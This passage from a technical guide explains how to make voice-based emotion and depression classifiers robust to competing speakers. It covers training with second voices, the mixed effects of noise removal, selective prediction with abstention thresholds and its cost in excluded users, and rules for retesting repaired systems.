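Developers can also add second voices to the classifier's training recordings and keep the target speaker's label. This helps when the model's earlier training didn't require it to distinguish the target speaker from other people. Labelling competing speech as negative does the same for a voice activity detector. In the emotion study, adding second voices raised accuracy on mixtures from 46.0% to 53.9%, still almost 18 points below accuracy on clean speech.

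Without an enrolment sample, the classifier has to infer from the mixture which speaker is the target, and it may use any consistent difference between targets and second voices in the training data. Mi and colleagues mixed acted conversations with audiobooks, so a classifier could improve partly by learning to ignore people who sound as if they are reading aloud. That wouldn't help when the second voice is also conversational, such as a brother talking on the phone. If the target was always the louder voice in training, the classifier may ignore a quiet target.

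The retest should use the same kind of recording for both voices and include mixtures in which the target speaker is quieter and talks less than the other speaker. If accuracy falls sharply on those mixtures, the classifier has learned a rule about loudness or speaking time.

### Noise removal

Speech enhancement programs are meant to reduce every sound except speech. Many divide the recording into small pieces by time and frequency and turn down the pieces that seem to be noise. This can help a classifier that is sensitive to fan or traffic noise. These programs aren't designed to remove other people's voices, because those are speech too.

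Programs that remove noise can also remove sounds that a classifier uses. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that denoising television dialogue lowered the performance of all its acoustic models, apparently because the program also removed subtle nonverbal vocal sounds. In *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025), enhancing noisy clinical recordings before disguising the voices did not consistently improve detection.

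Removing noise from a recording can make even word recognition worse. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) tested this kind of enhancement on medical speech recognition, and in one case with artificial noise, it raised a measure of word errors from 11% to 58%. The paper suggests that modern recognisers have already learned to handle noise and that enhancement adds unnatural distortions.

Noise removal did help in *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026), which studied speech recorded inside a very loud scanner. Compared with conventional signal processing, the best enhancement program raised the macro-F1 score for emotion recognition from 48.5 to 56.8 and the score for sadness from 29.4 to 44.9. The results probably differ because scanner noise hides so much more speech than a quiet fridge does that removing it is worth some damage to the voice.

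The simplest test is to run clean recordings, including sighs, sobs, whispers and long pauses, through the noise-removal program and count the labels that change. The developer should also compare the changes across classes, since a program that mistakes quiet speech for noise would affect depressed speakers more.

### Refusing to score

A classifier can also decline to give a result. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as passing uncertain cases to a person, a stronger model or further data collection. The classic rule, which *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits to Chow in 1970, weighs the risk of an error against the cost of refusing. If p is the probability that the woman is depressed, both kinds of error cost 1 and a refusal costs c, the classifier should refuse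 when:

min(p, 1 − p) > c

With c = 0.2, the classifier would give a result only if p were below 0.2 or above 0.8. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* uses a middle band in a similar way.

Neither detects when a clear score comes from the wrong person's voice, so the classifier needs a second rule for refusing, based on who is speaking. It could require a minimum amount of speech that matches an enrolment sample, or refuse when diarization finds a second person. *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recogniser with a similar rule, which rates each speaker's similarity to the sample and returns an empty transcript if nobody scores at least 3.

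An invented example shows the drawback. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 recordings of women without depression contain a second voice. As in the earlier test, the screen gives false alarms on 10% of recordings without a second voice and 30% of those with one. A detector correctly flags 160 of the 200 recordings with a second voice and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800. The screen does not score any of the 200 flagged recordings.

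| | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings scored | 1,000 | 800 |
| Scored recordings with a second voice | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms | 140 | 88 |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 11% |

The false-alarm rate falls almost to 10%, the rate for recordings without a second voice, but one woman in five gets no result, and the 40 second voices that the detector missed are as harmful as before. They may be more harmful than the average second voice if the detector tends to miss voices that sound like the target's.

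Refusals can also exclude the same people repeatedly. A woman living in a crowded flat may never get a result, and requiring a minimum amount of speech could exclude depressed people who say little. The retest should count refusals by class and by condition, then calculate the error rates among the accepted recordings in each condition.

### The retest rule

After any repair, the developer should rerun every condition in the original test, including clean speech and a silent target, using sounds and voices that are new to every part of the repaired system.

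The retest should include clean speech because a repair for mixtures can change results that were already good. When Rao and colleagues added extracted speech to the verifier's training data, its equal error rate on clean speech improved slightly, from 3.33% to 3.07%. But its minimum detection cost, which gives more weight to some errors than others, rose from 0.454 to 0.524 on one standard setting, so checking only the equal error rate would have missed the decline. Mi and colleagues report no results on clean speech or silent targets for their repaired systems, so we can't tell from the 68.3% whether joint training harmed either.

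Voices used in a retest have to be absent from the training data of the extractor, the diarizer and the noise-removal program as well as the classifier, which is easy to overlook with downloaded components. Many extractors are trained on mixtures of audiobook speech, so another set of audiobook mixtures is an easy test even with different readers. Home recordings and relatives' voices would be harder tests.

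The developer should test the whole chain as users will run it, because a noise-removal program can alter the voice that an extractor then compares with the enrolment sample. Repairs can also shift the scores on clean speech, so the developer may need to set the threshold again on separate clean recordings before retesting.

A developer who runs the old and new systems on the same files can count the labels that each repair corrected and the labels it spoiled. If the developer then uses these results to adjust the repair, the next retest needs different files, because these are no longer new to the repaired system.
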